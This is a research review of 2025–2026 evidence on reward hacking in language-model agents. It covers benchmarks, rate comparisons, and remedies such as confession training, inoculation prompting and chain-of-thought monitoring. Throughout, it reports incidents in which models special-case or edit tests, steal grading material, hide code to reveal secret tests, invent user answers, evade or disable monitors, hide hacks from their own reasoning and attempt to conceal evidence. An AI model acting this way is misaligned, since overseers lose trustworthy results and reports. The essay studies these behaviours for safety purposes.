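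Capability explains some of this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that the models before RL struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, so they had no chance to cheat. That inflates the figure for programming. It explains the 43% less convincingly, because picking the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question takes no skill.

The study also varied how long models reasoned before answering. More reasoning should reduce cheating if cheating is a reflex that better judgement could catch. All six models tested this way cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated at least as much without reasoning as with it. These results slightly support the view that models reason their way into hacks.

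Thaman found a much larger difference between DeepSeek-V3, which hacked in 0.6% of runs, and R1-Zero, which hacked in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. But R1-Zero is an experimental model that DeepSeek trained with RL straight from the raw text predictor, without the examples of good answers that V3 had learned from. Those examples may have suppressed cheating in V3, so the gap may not be due to RL alone. Thaman calls the result observational for this reason.

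Thaman's other results suggest that high capability alone isn't enough to make a model hack. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks and never hacked, while o3 completed 87.9% and hacked in 11.8% of runs. AISI likewise found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Task difficulty matters more. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, hacking rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. The post had left open whether greater capability would increase or reduce hacking, and this evidence suggests it does both. A more capable model should cheat less on any given task, because it finds the task easier, but more on the harder tasks that people go on to give it.

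### Cheating without a faulty grader

Even if RL causes the cheating, it could do so by rewarding cheats on badly built training tasks, or by instilling traits such as persistence that lead to cheating later. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations, because outsiders have no access to the companies' training tasks or to what the models did on them.

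Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that training has rewarded models for cheating. Companies build many training tasks by restoring public software projects to their state just before someone fixed a bug. If they do this carelessly, the later fix stays in the project's history, where a model can find it. Gui removed every such leak and gave coding models hard bugs to fix. Nearly all the models still searched for the existing fix, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and different models used similar sequences of commands. This looks like a habit learned from training tasks where the search used to work, though Gui infers this from the models' behaviour and did not observe their training.

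An experiment on a much smaller dataset shows that training can make a model cheat more even when no cheating is rewarded. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's username) had a model solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to special-case the tests. They threw away every solution that did so, then trained the model on the remaining solutions with the encouraging prompt removed. The model special-cased more than before.

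The likely reason is that the reasoning accompanying the honest solutions taught the model to think about the tests, even though every final answer was clean. About half of these reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. One reader suspected that some hacks had slipped through the filter. The final set had only 146 examples, and ariana_azarbal had checked many of them by hand, removing two or three special-cased solutions that the automatic judge had missed.

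The result is limited because the researchers trained by imitation instead of RL, using data from a model that was told to cheat, an instruction no company would give on purpose. The effect also seems to depend on whether considering a hack is new to the model. GPT-4.1 already hacked a lot, and it hacked less after the same training, though still more than after training that kept the original prompt. Ordinary RL could have a similar effect if it rewards correct answers that a model reached while thinking about its grader, but nobody has shown this in a company's training run.

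*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports something like the converse. The researchers trained a model first by imitation and then by RL, with a reward that the model could hack. When they removed every hack from the imitation data and repeated the RL run, hacking stayed near zero throughout. RL can only strengthen what a model sometimes tries, and this model hardly ever tried to cheat. A frontier model makes many more attempts in training, on more varied tasks, and its training data already includes text about cheating, so a company can't count on clean imitation data to prevent hacking.

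## Whether it has become more common, and what has been done about it

The post predicted that reward hacking would "get more common", which could mean that hacks do more damage or that models hack in a larger share of their runs. Its title also claims that hacks are becoming more elaborate. The 2026 evidence that hacks are more elaborate is good, the evidence that they do more damage is weaker, and the evidence on how often models hack is contradictory.

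### Bigger hacks

METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading material from the testing software. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the same model had twice worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them. Sixteen other attempts to do this failed. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

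None of the post's six main cases involved attacking anyone else's computers, so the most elaborate hacks have clearly become more elaborate since then. But these are striking cases that people chose to report, and the typical hack may have changed much less.

Cheating has also begun to spoil the measurement of what models can do. METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts such runs:

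| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

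The post had little more than anecdotes about ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) provides counts from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own staff. A language model judged each session for overselling, which means giving the user a false picture of how complete or well tested the work is, and for monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without permission. A second model challenged every verdict of severe misconduct.

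In SWE-chat, the judge found overselling in 34.7% of sessions and monitor evasion in 14.7%. Severe cases made up 1.8% and 1.9% of sessions, respectively. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned nothing sixteen times, and the agent invented an answer each time and saved the answers as the user's decisions. Transluce's own sessions had far lower rates and almost no severe cases.

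So serious misconduct reaches users, but these percentages are not rates of reward hacking, because many sessions have no test or score to game. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. The study has no earlier figures for comparison, so it cannot show an increase.

### Why the rates conflict

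In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set drawn from short programming puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, except among Anthropic's, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

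Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The model can see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that checks the features in combination. The researchers measure reward hacking as

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where s is the share of tests passed. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

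Some of these gaps came from blatant cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of test inputs. But a model can also have a gap if it writes every feature without cheating and fails to make them work together. That counts as reward hacking in the post's sense, but it isn't deliberate. The weaker models may just have been worse programmers.

A third benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), gave models 154 hard programming problems along with test files that they could read and edit. The May 2026 version, which includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, shows no significant trend in reward hacking over time, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models.

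Task difficulty could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose that models cheat only when they are stuck. Then

P(cheat) = P(stuck) × P(cheat | stuck).

A model that gets stuck on 40% of tasks and cheats on a fifth of those has a cheating rate of 8%. A stronger model that gets stuck on only 10% of tasks but cheats on half of those has a rate of 5%, so it looks more honest even though it is more likely to cheat when stuck. ImpossibleBench removes this advantage by using only tasks that no model can solve honestly. As Thaman points out, this doesn't test whether a model will cheat when an honest solution is available. ImpossibleBench also counts only cheats that work, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails will look honest.

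Newer models get stuck less often on a fixed benchmark like EvilGenie, so Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks instead of declining. In their data, OpenAI's Codex agent cheated much more often on problems where it was likely to get stuck. It hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct solutions, but on only one of the 145 well-posed problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a similar pattern from experience, in which cheating was quite common when agents worked for a long time on very difficult tasks, and the agents did not make the cheating clear in their reports.

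Difficulty can't fully explain cheating, because models cheat at very different rates even on tasks that none of them can pass honestly. On ImpossibleBench's software tasks with self-contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, while GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 examples to classify. AISI thinks training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

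How a model ranks also depends on the test, so there is no single rate of reward hacking that could be rising or falling. AISI ran each model 475 times on its cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Those differences are small enough to be chance, so the model that set METR's record did not stand out on these tasks.

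### The case for more research

Besides forecasting more reward hacking, Nishimura-Gasparian gave safety researchers further reasons to study it. Companies might train away the hacks they could see, and models might learn which misbehaviour people can detect. An AI adviser might then tell people what they want to hear, and an AI doing safety research might produce solutions that only look promising. Reward hacking is also practical to study, because it already happens and researchers can test remedies on real cases.

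*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* also gave four reasons not to work on the problem. One was that companies would fix it themselves, because cheating makes their products less useful and holds back further RL. Cheating has declined among Claude models on some benchmarks, which suggests that companies have made some progress. But METR's record for detected cheating was set in June 2026, 14 months after the post.

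A fall in visible cheating could also be misleading. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

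One objection to outside help is that, if companies could not fix reward hacking alone, it might speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. This has some experimental support. *Steering RL Training* describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the test. Afterwards it hacked about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% after training without the loophole. In some runs it also began to supply correct answers alongside the hack less often. When the researchers used a perfectly accurate detector to penalise or discard hacks, the model programmed at least as well as one trained without the loophole. A remedy like this would let a company train more capable models on flawed tasks. Whether that is a reason to avoid the work depends on how much one values slower progress.

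Some safety researchers also thought reward hacking mattered less than scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue an aim they would not approve of. The best evidence against this view is a study Anthropic published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model documents describing certain hacks, then trained it with RL on real Anthropic programming tasks vulnerable to those hacks. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack made the model much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

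The study shows that reward hacking can lead to severe misalignment, but not how often it does in released models, because the researchers had deliberately given the model knowledge of the hacks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes less severe misbehavior in models in use at the companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

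One commenter on the post questioned whether reward hacking and scheming were separate problems. The commenter considered any deceptive hack a kind of scheming, for example lying to a weaker grader model or disabling the mechanism that would have caught a shortcut. They expected companies to respond to hacking with more checks, which models would sometimes get around. Nishimura-Gasparian agreed that the categories overlap and edited the post to say so. They added that in some domains, strong enough oversight might make it impossible to reward hack without scheming.

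The remaining objection was that many valuable experiments require RL on a scale that only large companies can manage. Outsiders have since found ways around this limit. Nishimura-Gasparian's own study of May 2026 compared open models that companies had already trained. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two open-source test beds for Qwen3-4B, one for programming and one for medical conversations in which the model earns part of its reward by being sycophantic.

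Small experiments do not always produce the behaviour researchers want to study, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. RL produced less hacking than the team expected, perhaps because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models generalised it much more readily. A remedy's success on one small model may therefore be weak evidence that it would work on another, let alone on a frontier model.

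### Asking the model whether it cheated

Another commenter thought reward hacking was a great problem for researchers outside the companies to work on, and recommended remedies that don't require a separate way to detect hacks. The commenter thought these were more likely to be neglected, because companies would by default pay for better data and graders, and that they might keep working once models' output became too complex for people to check. The simplest version was to show the model a transcript of its work, ask whether it had reward hacked, and give the transcript a low reward if it answered yes.

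In a further reply, a commenter linked this to earlier research on measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge whether it has succeeded. That research relies on assumptions about what form the hacking takes, and the commenter doubted that anyone could solve the problem in a principled way without similar ones.

Asking the model whether it hacked works only if it answers honestly, and the simple version of this method gives it an incentive to lie, because admitting to a hack reduces its reward. The first commenter believed that current models would probably admit to hacking if pressed. In one of METR's tests, o3 did so, but AISI later found that models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating.

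In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI tried a version that removes the incentive to lie. The researchers trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the answer. This makes honest reports more likely, which helps detect cheating, but it does not by itself discourage cheating as the commenter had intended.

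### Sturdier tests and permission to hack

Companies have mostly tried to make cheating harder. Sara Price of Anthropic, quoted in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, describes strengthening the training environments as the company's main defence. Zhong and colleagues tested several ways to make cheating harder. Hiding the test files reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original, honest tasks. Giving models read-only access to the files restored that performance, but models could still special-case the tests.

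Cheating also fell when the researchers let models stop and flag a faulty task for a human. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions reduced cheating too. On the puzzle tasks with self-contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a stricter one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the stricter prompt.

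Blocking one way to cheat can lead a capable model to try others. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where models had been finding solutions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

With inoculation prompting, the developer instead tells the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is allowed, then removes this permission when training is over. If the model hacks and earns a reward, it has still followed its instructions, so training does not reinforce disobedience. The developer can also see which training tasks are hackable.

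In Anthropic's experiments, this was better than human feedback at preventing the wider misbehaviour that came with learned hacking. Why it works is poorly understood, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. *Conditional Misalignment*, an April 2026 paper that Rogero cites, found that common remedies can leave misbehaviour in place but hidden until something in the prompt triggers it.

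### Monitoring, and the danger of penalising what models write

In Zhong and colleagues' study, language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short puzzles, but only 42 to 65% on larger software projects. Monitors have an advantage when they can read the chain of thought, and METR found that the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes.

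An obvious next step is to penalise a model in training whenever a monitor flags an attempt. This can work when the monitor judges the model's actions. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalties reduced hacking more than discarding flagged attempts did, but that penalties from less accurate monitors did more harm to the model's programming ability.

Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning is riskier, because the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. When Baker and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2025, the model stopped mentioning its hacks but hacked only slightly less. In its evaluation of Sol, METR credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because this puts less pressure on a model to hide its intentions.

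*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests a way to use a monitor without teaching the model to evade it. Whenever the monitor flagged an action, the developer would have the model try again and train only on the second attempt. If the model's first attempts began to change anyway, the developer would see the monitor flag fewer of them.
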